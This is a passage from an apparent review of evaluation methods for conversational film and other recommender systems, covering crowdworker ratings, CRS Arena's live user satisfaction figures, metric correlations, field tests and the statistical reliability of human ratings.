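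The last explanation is that the two studies may not have tested the same KGSF. Manzoor and Jannach trained KBRD and KGSF themselves, using the developers' code, settings and data splits. Training the same neural network twice gives somewhat different models, and a bad run could produce this result. KBRD scored between 3.46 and 3.62 in all three experiments, which gives no sign of a training problem. KGSF appears in only one, so its scores can't be checked for consistency in the same way. Comparing the retrained KGSF's Recall@10 with the published 18.3% would be a quick test.

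Of the four explanations, the different question is the best supported, and the retraining most needs checking. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is good evidence that KGSF's published advantages don't guarantee better replies, but weaker evidence that KBRD is the better system.

### Students against the crowd

The human studies also give conflicting results for DeepCRS and KBRD. The doctoral students accepted 69% of DeepCRS's replies and 58% of KBRD's. Crowdworkers rated KBRD higher twice, by 0.45 and 0.33 points, which agrees with the annotators Chen and colleagues used when they introduced KBRD.

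The change from a yes/no question to a five-point scale explains some of this. A student would answer "yes" for a dull reply that fits the conversation, but a crowdworker might give it only a 3. DeepCRS reused a few dozen sentences, and Zhou and colleagues describe its replies as short and repetitive, so it could well have had more acceptable replies than KBRD but fewer good ones.

The scale can't easily explain the whole difference. The students rejected 42% of KBRD's replies. If the crowd had given a 1 to the same share of replies and a 5 to all the others, the average would have been 3.32, but it was 3.52. If the crowd had given those replies a 2 instead, the others would have needed to average 4.62. The crowd must therefore have given a 3 or better to many replies of the kind the students rejected, unless the new sample of dialogues happened to suit KBRD much better.

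The students read each dialogue as a whole, so they noticed when a system recommended the same film again and marked it down. The crowdworkers couldn't do this because they judged single turns. KBRD repeated itself more than DeepCRS did, but only the students marked it down for this. *CRS Arena* (2024) criticizes Manzoor and Jannach's work for testing replies in a fixed context and not a sequence of them.

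The students could also read what the seeker wrote next. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2024) reports that crowdworkers rate a reply differently when they see the user's follow-up message. In that study the user was responding to the reply being rated, but in the students' files the seeker was responding to the human recommender, so the follow-up could make a sensible reply from the system look out of place. That would affect both systems, and there is no obvious reason why it would hurt KBRD more.

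The crowd's ranking is better supported for the quality of single replies, because 118 people in two experiments agree on it, although the same researchers ran both. The students' labels are a better guide to how well the systems perform over a whole dialogue, but their ranking comes from very few judges.

### Newer systems

In 2024, Manzoor and colleagues returned to CRB-CRS and compared it with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). They recruited participants on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site for research, and 190 passed all the checks. Each participant rated replies from only one of the two systems. ChatGPT averaged 4.13 and CRB-CRS 3.47. ChatGPT got the top rating for 48% of its replies, more than twice as often as CRB-CRS.

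ChatGPT's 0.66-point lead is far larger than the 0.16 to 0.25 points by which Manzoor and Jannach's systems had beaten the runner-up, so the finding that it is better is safe. The score for CRB-CRS is more surprising, because the same system had averaged 3.78 three years earlier with the same settings, dataset and scale. The drop of 0.31 is twice the lead over KBRD that Manzoor and Jannach had reported as significant.

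The raters now came from another site, the dialogues were a new sample, and each rating came with additional questions about accuracy and language, which may have made people more critical. CRB-CRS also no longer appeared beside KBRD and KGSF, whose weaker replies may have made it look better. Whatever the cause, an average of 3.78 depends on the experiment as well as the system, so a new system's 4.1 can't be compared with an old system's 3.6 from another experiment.

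Manzoor and colleagues also compared the ratings with automatic scores, including four versions of BLEU, and no correlation was above 0.2. The 2016 study of Twitter and Ubuntu replies had left open whether BLEU might do better in a narrower task, but it didn't in film recommendation, at least with these two systems.

No independent team appears to have repeated the side-by-side design with current systems, and teams that introduce new systems still mostly use small panels. *Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a larger study, in which 60 crowdworkers tested four systems on film recommendation, including the researchers' own, DREAMS. The crowdworkers held conversations with the systems instead of rating replies to recorded ones.

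## Users talking to the systems themselves

When users talk to a recommender system themselves, nobody has to guess their tastes, and they notice how long each reply takes. They also have to deal with the effects of the system's earlier replies, because each new reply builds on those rather than on a human recommender's recorded messages.

Errors therefore build up over a conversation. The doctoral students accepted 58% of KBRD's replies. If each reply independently had that chance of being acceptable, a conversation with five replies would have about a 7% chance ($0.58^5$) of containing no failures. The students found no problem in 5 of 70 KBRD dialogues, which is also about 7%. Live conversations could go worse, because when a system misunderstands the user, its mistaken reply becomes part of the input for the next one.

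Live conversation can also help a system, because a live user can answer its questions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, looked at 100 cases in which ChatGPT had failed the offline test. In 36 of them, it had asked the seeker a question. For example, one seeker said he liked comedies. The human recommender named two, while ChatGPT asked whether he had a favourite comedy or actor. The question was sensible, since hundreds of films fit the request, but nobody in a recorded dialogue can answer it, so the test counts a miss.

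### CRS Arena

*CRS Arena* is a website where people chat with two unnamed systems, one after the other, to get film recommendations. They talk to each until they feel satisfied or frustrated, then click the matching button, after which they can't return to that chat. Then they vote for the better system or declare a tie, and can add a comment. The site always picks the two systems that have had the fewest conversations.

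The nine systems come from five designs, including the familiar KBRD and CRB-CRS. BARCOR and UniCRS build on pre-trained language models, and the fifth design, by Wang and colleagues, combines ChatGPT with a second model that matches its replies to films in the dataset. CRB-CRS has only a ReDial version, while the other four designs each have one version using ReDial and one using OpenDialKG, a set of 13,802 dialogues about films, books, sports and music.

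The researchers opened the site to the public in September 2024 and collected 254 conversations in about ten days. They also paid workers on Prolific, who produced another 220 in about seven hours at roughly £1.33 per pair of conversations. Joko and Hasibi, who had crowdworkers rate the same conversations for *FACE*, dropped seven as unsuitable, for instance because the user had sent only one message. That leaves 467, the number that Bernard and Balog analysed.

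The table shows the users' verdicts next to two automatic scores. Recall@1 comes from the offline tests by Wang and colleagues, and the last column is a measure that Bernard and Balog proposed. *CRS Arena* gives the verdicts only as percentages, but these match the whole-number counts below, which add up to 474 conversations.

| System | Satisfied users | Recall@1 | Accepted films per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
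| ChatGPT, OpenDialKG | 23 of 44 (52.3%) | 0.310 | 0.037 |
| ChatGPT, ReDial | 24 of 53 (45.3%) | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| BARCOR, ReDial | 14 of 47 (29.8%) | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| BARCOR, OpenDialKG | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 0.312 | 0.018 |
| UniCRS, ReDial | 5 of 49 (10.2%) | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| KBRD, ReDial | 5 of 62 (8.1%) | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| CRB-CRS, ReDial | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | – | 0.023 |
| UniCRS, OpenDialKG | 2 of 42 (4.8%) | 0.308 | 0.006 |
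| KBRD, OpenDialKG | 1 of 59 (1.7%) | 0.231 | 0.004 |

The best system satisfied about half its users, and six of the nine systems satisfied fewer than one in six. Overall, 87 of the 474 conversations (18%) ended with a satisfied user.

These percentages probably make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. With only two buttons, a mildly pleased user has to choose between "satisfied" and "frustrated". The site also ran on two processor cores, and the researchers observed long delays with some models. ChatGPT's replies came from OpenAI's servers, so the limited hardware probably affected it less than the other models.

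The samples are also small, so the 52.3% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The bottom five systems each satisfied between one and five people, and even the widest gap among them (10.2% against 1.7%) isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The data support a rough grouping, with ChatGPT on top, the ReDial version of BARCOR probably next and the rest well behind, but not a full ranking of all nine.

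The two groups of users mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between their satisfaction figures. The one large exception was the ReDial version of ChatGPT, which satisfied 58.6% of the public visitors but 29.2% of the paid workers. The workers were told to exchange at least five messages with each system, while visitors could stop at the first good suggestion, so the workers may have run into more of its failures. Part of the gap could also be chance, since the figures come from 29 conversations with visitors and 24 with workers.

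### Recall and satisfaction

Bernard and Balog ranked the systems by satisfaction and by each automatic measure, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If they agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

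In the study, Kendall's tau between Recall@1 and user satisfaction was 0.07. The offline tests don't include CRB-CRS, which leaves eight systems and 28 pairs. Recall@1 and satisfaction rank 15 of these pairs in the same order and 13 in the opposite order, so on this evidence Recall@1 predicts which of two systems users prefer only slightly better than chance.

This result is weaker than it looks because the Recall figures come from two different test sets. They range from 0.23 to 0.31 on OpenDialKG and from 0.03 to 0.05 on ReDial. KBRD's score is eight times higher on OpenDialKG, but this gap reflects the difference between the test sets, so it is no evidence of which version of KBRD is better. Scores from different test sets are not a sound basis for ranking systems, and 16 of the 28 pairs compare such scores.

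The other 12 pairs compare systems tested on the same data. Recall and satisfaction agree on nine of these pairs and disagree on three. The tau is 0.33 among the four ReDial systems and 0.67 among the four OpenDialKG systems. That isn't strong evidence in favour of Recall either, since random orderings of the systems in each set would agree on at least nine pairs about 12% of the time. These conversations therefore can't establish how well Recall tracks satisfaction within one test set. The case against Recall rests more on its other problems, such as counting only one answer as right and giving credit for repeated films.

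*CRS Arena* reports a rank correlation of −0.24 between Recall@10 and the ranking from users' votes. The same caution applies to this figure, because it also mixes the two test sets.

### Counting accepted films

Bernard and Balog wanted a measure that takes into account what users gain from a conversation and what it costs them. They define utility as the reward divided by the cost and compare three versions:

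- **Success rate** is the share of conversations in which the user accepts at least one recommendation. It ignores cost.
- **Successful recommendation round ratio** divides each conversation into rounds. A round starts when the system recommends something and ends when the user accepts or rejects it. The score is the share of rounds that end in acceptance, averaged over conversations.
- **Reward-per-dialogue-length** is the number of accepted recommendations divided by the number of turns, also averaged over conversations.

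If $D$ is the set of conversations, $|d|$ the number of turns in conversation $d$ and $|I_{acc}|$ the number of recommendations that the user accepted in it, the last measure is

$$\text{RDL} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{|I_{acc}|}{|d|}$$

Suppose a system talks with three users. The first accepts one film in ten turns, for a score of 0.1. The second accepts two films in eight turns, for a score of 0.25. The third leaves after six turns without accepting anything, for a score of 0. The average is about 0.12. If the first user had accepted her film in five turns, that conversation's score would have doubled, but the success rate would still have been two thirds.

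Reward-per-dialogue-length had a tau of 0.78 with satisfaction, success rate 0.67 and the round ratio 0.32. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine systems, reward-per-dialogue-length ordered 32 the same way as user satisfaction, and success rate ordered 30 the same way. Three of the four pairs that reward-per-dialogue-length ordered differently include CRB-CRS, which ranks fourth on that measure and seventh on satisfaction.

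A tau of 0.78 over nine systems is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A strong correlation is also to be expected, because Reward-per-dialogue-length is computed from the user's own messages, whereas Recall@1 is computed from what crowdworkers said to each other years earlier. Someone who has just typed "great, I'll watch that" is likely to click "satisfied". The need for live conversations limits how useful the new measure is, since a researcher who has live users can ask them whether they are satisfied. It would help most with logs of conversations whose users were never asked.

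The stronger claim, that reward-per-dialogue-length is the best of the measures, isn't well established. Bernard and Balog chose it and tested it on the same conversations. Its lead over success rate is only two pairs out of 36, in a satisfaction ranking whose lower half is mostly noise. They repeated the comparison on the four systems that users liked best, where the tau was 1.0, but those conversations are part of the same data, and four systems make only six pairs.

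The counts of accepted films are also unreliable. The language model Mistral NeMo labelled each message by type, such as recommendation, acceptance or rejection. When Bernard and Balog checked its labels against 77 dialogues labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it had labelled as acceptances were correct. Conversations on the site averaged about ten messages, so CRB-CRS's score of 0.023 corresponds to roughly a dozen accepted films in 60 conversations. At that error rate, perhaps five of the dozen weren't acceptances.

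The round ratio seems to have the same problem. It is zero for both versions of KBRD and for the OpenDialKG version of UniCRS, although all three have some accepted films by the other measure. An acceptance can fall outside every round only if a label is wrong or missing, or if a user accepts a film that the system hadn't recommended. Bernard and Balog themselves suspect that labelling errors caused the measure's poor result.

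Dividing by the number of turns also treats every turn as an equal burden on the user. In a 2021 study covered by *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Iovine and colleagues found that people who typed in ordinary language answered fewer questions but took longer than people who used buttons. Someone who enjoys talking about films may not find a long conversation a burden.

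A test on new conversations would settle most of this, but nobody appears to have run one. *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* applies the measure to recorded dialogues and changes the reward to a full point for a film the original seeker liked and half a point for a relevant one the seeker had already seen. UniCRS scored 0.041 and ReFICR, a newer and much larger model, scored 0.074, although both had a Recall@1 of 0.049. Because no live users took part, these scores don't show whether people would prefer ReFICR.

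Rankings of so few systems can also make an unsuitable measure look good. In *FACE*, crowdworkers' ratings of the Arena conversations had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with published Recall@1 scores, but 0.80 with Distinct-3. Distinct-3 probably correlated well because the systems built on better language models produced more varied text and were also better liked.

### CRB-CRS and KBRD, live

Crowdworkers had rated CRB-CRS's individual replies slightly above KBRD's. Bernard and Balog point out that the live users ranked KBRD higher, which seems to contradict that result.

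The simplest reading of both studies is that KBRD and CRB-CRS are about equally good. Each system satisfied five people, KBRD out of 62 and CRB-CRS out of 63. Three of the seven conversations dropped later were with CRB-CRS and one was with KBRD. If all four of those users were frustrated, dropping them gives CRB-CRS a satisfaction rate of 8.3% and KBRD 8.2%, which reverses the order. KBRD's lead in the votes is slightly clearer. *CRS Arena* converts the votes into Elo ratings, a method from chess in which the winner takes points from the loser, and KBRD has 994 points to CRB-CRS's 930. One direct win between evenly matched systems changes the gap by 16 points, so KBRD's lead equals about four wins. The crowdworkers' preference for CRB-CRS was also marginal.

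The difference in how favorably the two groups judged the systems is much harder to dismiss. Crowdworkers gave these systems average meaningfulness scores of 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5, but more than nine in ten live users left frustrated.

The users' comments help to explain this. They complained of slowness, repetition, missing information and irrelevant replies from systems that had misunderstood them. Some said that CRB-CRS had recommended relevant films but was slow and stubborn and kept misunderstanding them. This fits its fourth place for accepted films and the fact that it can only adapt recorded replies. Ratings of single replies can't capture slowness or stubbornness.

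Users' expectations may also have changed. Crowdworkers rated the two systems in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By September 2024 many visitors had probably used it, and some had just talked to the ChatGPT-based system in the first half of their session.

### What other studies of users measure

Most studies with real users measure more than satisfaction. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* systematically reviews 23 studies, selected from 356 records up to May 2025, which together measured 71 different qualities. Satisfaction was the most common, in 18 studies, followed by personalisation in nine and usefulness in seven. Twelve studies also recorded behaviour, such as conversation length or the share of recommendations that users accepted. Few used interviews or diaries.

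Only two of the 23 studies tested systems built on large language models. In one, Granada and colleagues (2023) gave 27 people a film recommender based on GPT-3.5, either with or without information about their tastes. In the personalised group, 40% agreed with all the positive statements in the questionnaire, compared with 10% in the other group. A ranking score similar in purpose to Recall had a correlation of only 0.26 with users' preferences. And 22% of the recommended films weren't available on the streaming service, so users couldn't have watched them there.

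In the other study, Yun and Lim (2025) had people talk to a GPT-based music recommender and keep a diary. Users described emotional support and a better understanding of their own taste, but the system's limited memory and generic answers frustrated them. Problems like limited memory only show up when people return to a system. The review describes this work as a three-week diary study in one place and as a single-session experiment in another, so its criticism that neither study followed users over time may be wrong about this one.

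The review's count of two studies on language models is too low, since it omits Zhang and Chen's study of a recommender based on ChatGPT. More have followed, such as the 2026 test of DREAMS. But most of these studies still use single sessions with paid participants, who have less reason than real customers to care which film they end up with.

Some studies of user experience don't involve a live system. Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Preferences for Interaction Styles in Conversational Recommender System*, gave 139 people two scripted dialogues about buying clothes, one brisk and one exploratory, and asked which they preferred. Scripts let them keep the length and content the same and vary only the style. They acknowledge that scripts lack the back-and-forth of a real conversation.

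Real users still find unexpected problems with current language models. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) is about a related kind of tool, which searches for sources and writes a research report tailored to the reader. Researchers who used such a tool for their own projects raised problems with the personalisation that offline tests had missed.

### Field tests

Participants in all of these studies know they are testing something, whereas customers in a field test use the system for their own purposes. The company running the test can count how many customers take a suggestion, buy something or come back the following month.

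*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a randomized test inside Concierge, a chat assistant for people looking for a home. The researchers gave half the users the assistant's usual list of properties and the other half a list reordered by a language model. Over more than 200,000 recommendations, the reordered lists led to 4.8% more scheduled visits. Arranging to see a property takes effort, so a scheduled visit is better evidence of a useful suggestion than a click or a rating.

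A study like *CRS Arena* would be too small to detect an effect of this size. If 5% of users normally schedule a visit, a company would need about 130,000 users in each group to reliably detect a 4.8% relative increase, from 5% to 5.24%. Few academics can get near that number. Companies can, but they have to build a second version of the system first.

The Concierge test changed only the order of the properties, so it doesn't show whether the assistant converses well. The same set-up could be used to test that, for instance by having the assistant ask half the users a question first and give the rest recommendations immediately.

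Jannach found few published field tests in his review of 127 papers, and he describes some weaker designs that researchers have used instead. In 2002, for example, Delgado and Davidson compared visitors to a tourism website who had used its recommender with visitors who hadn't. Without random assignment, this comparison can mislead, because people who choose to use a recommender may already be more interested in booking. Zanker and colleagues (2006) tracked how an online shop's sales were spread across its products after it introduced a conversational recommender, but other changes in the shop over the same period could also have affected the spread.

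More field tests may follow as companies use language models to talk to customers. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) presents randomized field evidence for an agent trained on commercial conversations, but that agent's job is to sell. A seller counts more sales as success even if the customer would have been happier with something else. A field test of a recommender therefore also needs to measure whether people were glad they took the advice, for example by tracking returned goods or films abandoned after ten minutes.

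## How far human ratings can be trusted

Few research groups can run a field test or attract hundreds of live users, so most still ask outsiders to rate recorded dialogues. These ratings are useful only if they depend more on the dialogue than on the rater. In 2026, Müller and colleagues tested this for all 18 dimensions of CRS-Que, the questionnaire on users' experience of a CRS.

The researchers drew 200 dialogues from ReDial and recruited 124 native English speakers on Prolific. Each participant read ten dialogues, nine from this set and one control that was known to be bad and that a careful reader should rate low. Taking the seeker's point of view, participants answered 18 questions about each dialogue on a five-point scale. Two extra items told them which answer to select. The researchers excluded seven people who failed a check or finished implausibly fast. The other 117 completed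 1,053 questionnaires on the 200 dialogues, four to eight per dialogue.

The median participant took 23 minutes, or about 2.3 minutes per dialogue. A typical ReDial dialogue has 18 short messages and takes about half a minute to read, leaving roughly six seconds for each answer.

### How much of a rating comes from the dialogue

Müller and colleagues split each rating into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

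$y_{ij}$ is the rating that person $j$ gives dialogue $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $u_i$ is how far the dialogue lies above or below that average, $v_j$ is how lenient or harsh the person is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, such as a mistake or a personal reaction to one film.

Suppose accuracy ratings average 3.6. A dialogue's well-chosen films raise its rating by 0.5, but the rater's harshness lowers it by 0.4 and her dislike of superhero films lowers it by another 0.7. She gives the dialogue a 3, although it is better than average. The researcher wants to measure only the 0.5 that comes from the dialogue itself.

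The model estimates how much each part varies across all the ratings. The reliability of a single rating is the dialogue's share of the total variance:

$$R_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dialogue}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{dialogue}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

When a researcher averages the ratings of $k$ people, their leniency and noise partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is

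$$R_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dialogue}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{dialogue}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}})/k} = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

Reliability is 0 if the ratings don't depend on the dialogue and 1 if they depend only on the dialogue. $R_1$ is also the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same dialogues.

The table gives the study's results for half of the dimensions. The last column isn't in the study but follows from the formula.

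| Dimension | One rater | About five raters | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Trust and confidence | 0.26 | 0.64 | 9 |
| Response quality | 0.22 | 0.59 | 11 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 13 |
| Interaction adequacy | 0.15 | 0.48 | 17 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

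Müller and colleagues follow a common guideline that calls reliability below 0.50 poor, up to 0.75 moderate and anything higher good. With about five raters, reliability was moderate on 15 of the 18 dimensions and poor on the other three. With a single rater, it was poor on all 18. Raters agreed most on whether the recommendations suited the seeker and were useful, and least on whether the recommender seemed human. Carelessness probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement, because only seven people failed the checks.

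### How many raters are enough

Solving the formula for $k$ gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability $T$:

$$k = \frac{T}{1-T}\cdot\frac{1-R_1}{R_1}$$

For a target of 0.75, the first fraction is 3, so accuracy needs 3 × 0.70/0.30 = 7 raters per dialogue and humanness needs 3 × 0.88/0.12 = 22.

By Müller and colleagues' own formula, adding raters can make ratings reliable even on dimensions with a low signal-to-noise ratio, as long as the dialogues differ at all, because $R_k$ approaches 1 as the number of raters $k$ grows. This contradicts their claim that "adding raters cannot compensate for inherently low signal-to-noise dimensions". Reliability rises slowly, but the extra raters are affordable. Having 22 people rate each of 200 dialogues would take about 490 participants, or roughly £1,800 at the study's rate of £3.75 each, before platform fees. Seven raters per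 dialogue would cost about £580.

The numbers of raters are uncertain. Müller and colleagues report no margins of error, but a standard approximation for a study of this size gives ranges of about 5 to 10 raters for accuracy and 14 to 45 for humanness.

Their warning does hold in another sense. The average rapport rating from twenty-two outsiders can be very stable and still have little to do with what the seeker felt.

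A study that compares two systems needs a precise average for each system, not reliable scores for individual dialogues, so it is better to spread the same number of ratings over more dialogues. With $R_1$ at 0.30, the standard error of the average is about one and a half times as large when five people rate each of 200 dialogues as when one person rates each of 1,000. Crowdworker studies with few ratings per reply can therefore still rank systems properly.

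Having more raters matters when checking an automatic score against human judgement dialogue by dialogue. Even a score that tracked the quality of the dialogues perfectly would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.30} = 0.55$ with one person's accuracy ratings and 0.35 with their humanness ratings. With five raters, the maximum for accuracy rises to 0.83. Müller and colleagues rightly object to benchmarks that treat a single person's label as the truth. However, their recommendations describe accuracy as especially prone to noise, while in their own results it is among the two most reliable dimensions.

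### The coefficients of zero

Müller and colleagues also fitted a simpler "one-way" model that has no term for the rater, so differences in leniency become part of the noise. Its reliability was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 dimensions, even for the average of five raters. For the other dimension, transparency, it was 0.22 for one rater and 0.60 for the average of five. They conclude that differences between strict and lenient raters hide the differences between dialogues unless the model accounts for leniency.

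The zeros are almost certainly wrong. The formula for $R_1$ already has the rater variance in its denominator, and the simpler model only moves that variance into the noise term. The total stays the same, so the one-way coefficient for accuracy should be close to 0.30 for one rater and 0.69 for five. The transparency results fit this, since both models give the same values. Müller and colleagues attribute the match to raters hardly differing in leniency on transparency, but with raters assigned at random, the two models should roughly match however much the raters differ.

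Krippendorff's alpha, reported in the same table, also shows some agreement among raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it was 0.28 for accuracy and 0.14 for humanness. These values are above 0 even though alpha, like the one-way model, is affected by differences in leniency. When a harsh rater gives a dialogue a 2 and a lenient one gives it a 4, alpha counts a disagreement, although Müller and colleagues believe it avoids this problem because it uses the order of the ratings.

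Chance is not a realistic explanation either, because a study of this size would almost never produce an estimate below 0.2 if the true value were 0.30. The most likely cause is that the fitting software got stuck at a dialogue variance of zero, which can happen with models of this kind. Müller and colleagues have released their data and code, so someone could check this. Until then, the one-way column is best ignored. The other measures agree with each other, and the conclusions about individual dimensions are based on them.

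### The halo effect

To see whether raters really distinguish 18 qualities, Müller and colleagues averaged the ratings for each dialogue, correlated every pair of dimensions and let a program group those that rose and fell together. Thirteen of the 18 fell into three groups:

- satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use the system and act on its recommendations
- user control, adaptability and attentiveness
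- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

The three groups were also closely related to one another. Humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability each stood alone.

Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, meaning that a rater forms one overall impression and lets it influence the answers to more specific questions. That is plausible, since raters spent about six seconds per answer. But the correlations alone don't prove it, because a recommender who picks suitable films may really be more useful and satisfying.

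Researchers could run a better test on the existing data by correlating the accuracy ratings from half of each dialogue's raters with the satisfaction ratings from the other half. One rater's personal impression can't affect both sets, so any drop in the correlation would show how much of it came from individual raters' halo effects.

The five dimensions that appeared separate from the rest also have the lowest reliability, and noise weakens correlations. Even if humanness and accuracy were perfectly correlated, their averaged ratings would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.41 \times 0.69} = 0.53$, unless the raters' errors on the two questions were also correlated. Humanness and rapport may therefore look like separate qualities partly because outside raters score them inconsistently.

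Müller and colleagues recommend rating transcripts on a small core of dimensions, such as satisfaction and usefulness. That seems sensible, since 18 questions take much longer to answer and mostly measure the same thing. People who use a system themselves may still be able to tell its qualities apart. In Zhang and Chen's live study of a recommender based on ChatGPT, the group given a ready-made opening message rated the explanations higher but the accuracy of the book recommendations lower.

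Instructions can also create a halo effect. Siro and colleagues found that satisfaction with a turn correlated at 0.61 with the relevance of the recommendation and at 0.31 with its interestingness. But the same workers rated relevance and interestingness first, and were then told to base their overall impression on those two ratings. For whole dialogues, they were also told to base the overall rating on their earlier answers. The instructions therefore produced some of the correlation. The comparison between relevance and interestingness is more reliable than the absolute figures, because the same instruction applied to both.

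### Why the doctoral students agreed so much more

The doctoral students who judged whether DeepCRS's and KBRD's replies were meaningful had a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. In the study by Müller and colleagues, the crowdworkers' agreement (alpha) was at most 0.28. Much of this gap comes from the two groups rating different things.

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, so it depends on how much they differ. If the dialogues in the 2026 study had had four times the variance in accuracy, with the same rater noise, $R_1$ would have risen from 0.30 to 0.63. The students read machine replies, more than a third of which failed, often blatantly, whereas the crowdworkers read conversations between two people, most of which went reasonably well. In the annotations of 200 ReDial dialogues by Siro and colleagues,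 satisfactory dialogues outnumbered unsatisfactory ones by about three to one. Humanness is the extreme case, because every recommender in ReDial was human and there was little real difference to detect.

Agreement between raters also depends on the rating scale. Two people who would give a reply a 4 and a 5 disagree on a five-point scale, but both answer "yes" when asked whether the reply is meaningful.

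Chance-corrected agreement falls further when most dialogues get the same rating, a problem James (2026) discusses in an overview of agreement measures. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of dialogues. If each calls half the dialogues satisfactory, their kappa is 0.60. If each calls three quarters satisfactory, their kappa drops to 0.47, because they would agree more often by chance.

Crowdworkers agreed more when the dialogues varied more in quality. The dialogues in CRSArena-Eval come from nine systems of very uneven quality, and the average alpha was 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the same aspects in Siro and colleagues' ReDial annotations. Variety may not be the only reason, because the CRSArena-Eval workers also had to pass a quiz. *FACE* also reports that the first three annotators settled 92% of the tasks. This does not necessarily mean much stronger agreement, because settling a task seems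 to have required only a majority, which three people choosing at random on a four-point scale would reach 62.5% of the time.

Agreement may fall as systems improve. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had two outsiders compare each of 175 pairs of dialogues and choose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". Even though they were comparing dialogues instead of rating them, the two agreed only 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. Leaving out the ties raised this to 65.1% and 0.30. The dialogues involved recent language models, whose differences are probably subtler than those between a sensible reply and an unfinished sentence.

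### Outsiders and the people in the conversation

Even raters who agree with each other can be wrong about the seeker. The seekers in ReDial did not fill in the CRS-Que questionnaire, so Müller and colleagues could not check the outside raters' answers against the seekers' own.

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Standing in Your Shoes*, made this kind of comparison for film recommendations that involved no dialogue. Sixteen users each rated 15 films they had seen and wrote a sentence about each. The users then rated films proposed by six simple recommenders. Nineteen other people, the assessors, read a user's 15 ratings and comments and guessed how that user would rate the proposed films. Three assessors made a guess for each film.

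The assessors agreed with the users (alpha = 0.39) almost as well as with each other (alpha = 0.43). An assessor's guess matched the user's rating exactly for 32.9% of films and came within one point for 77.8%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered 3 would come within one point for 76.2% of films, going by the published distribution of the users' ratings. Its typical error would also be slightly smaller than the assessors' (1.22 points against 1.24). The assessors did pick up something about individual taste, since their guesses had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' ratings. But a single outsider's guess is a poor substitute for asking the user, even when the outsider has read 15 ratings with comments, which is far more than most ReDial seekers reveal. The assessors also overrated the films that users disliked, which are the ones a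 recommender most needs to avoid.

The same guesses were much better for comparing systems. Lu and colleagues ranked the recommenders by the users' ratings and by the assessors' guesses. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the scoring method, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for a conventional offline test on the users' past ratings. Errors about individual films largely cancel when averaged over many films. However, the study had only 16 users, and one of the six systems picked films at random, which probably made the ranking easier.

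Outside raters do better when they can tell whether the system succeeded. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) used 128 laboratory calls to an automated bus information service. The 38 callers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 throughout each call, and advanced students of computer science and engineering later rated the recordings. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa (which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones) of 0.5. A little of this agreement came from the convention that every call started at 5. Listeners could hear whether a caller got the bus time, but they can't tell from a recorded conversation whether someone will enjoy a recommended film.

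Ultes and colleagues generally recommend using experts' ratings, because rating a call while making it is a nuisance and lengthens the call. But in their own experiment, experts and callers apparently reacted to different things. The researchers trained programs to predict the callers' ratings from features of the call. The best one predicted 50% of the ratings correctly, averaged over the five levels, where guessing would give 20%. When they trained the same program on the experts' ratings, it predicted only 34% of the callers' ratings correctly.

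Siro and colleagues tried to bring outside workers' ratings closer to the seeker's own view by showing them the seeker's next message and telling them to judge from that. If the seeker wrote "I don't like that movie," the workers were to rate the recommendation irrelevant, whatever they thought of it. This works when seekers react clearly. But in some dialogues, all the workers thought the suggestions were good and could not make sense of the seeker's response. One worker commented that the system was helpful "but the user was difficult". The seeker may have had a reason that never appeared in the text.

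### Who the raters are

If leniency varies from person to person, the choice of raters can shift a system's average. In a 2023 study of what affects meaningfulness ratings, Manzoor and colleagues looked for such patterns in the ratings that 90 crowdworkers had given to KBRD and CRB-CRS, leaving out one person who had not stated a gender. In their regression, naming films raised the ratings and extra length lowered them slightly.

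Three rater characteristics also had statistically significant effects. Gender was associated with a difference of 0.17 points, each step in education with a drop of 0.06, and each step in film knowledge with a rise of 0.06. These effects are small compared with the unexplained part of a single rating, which had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

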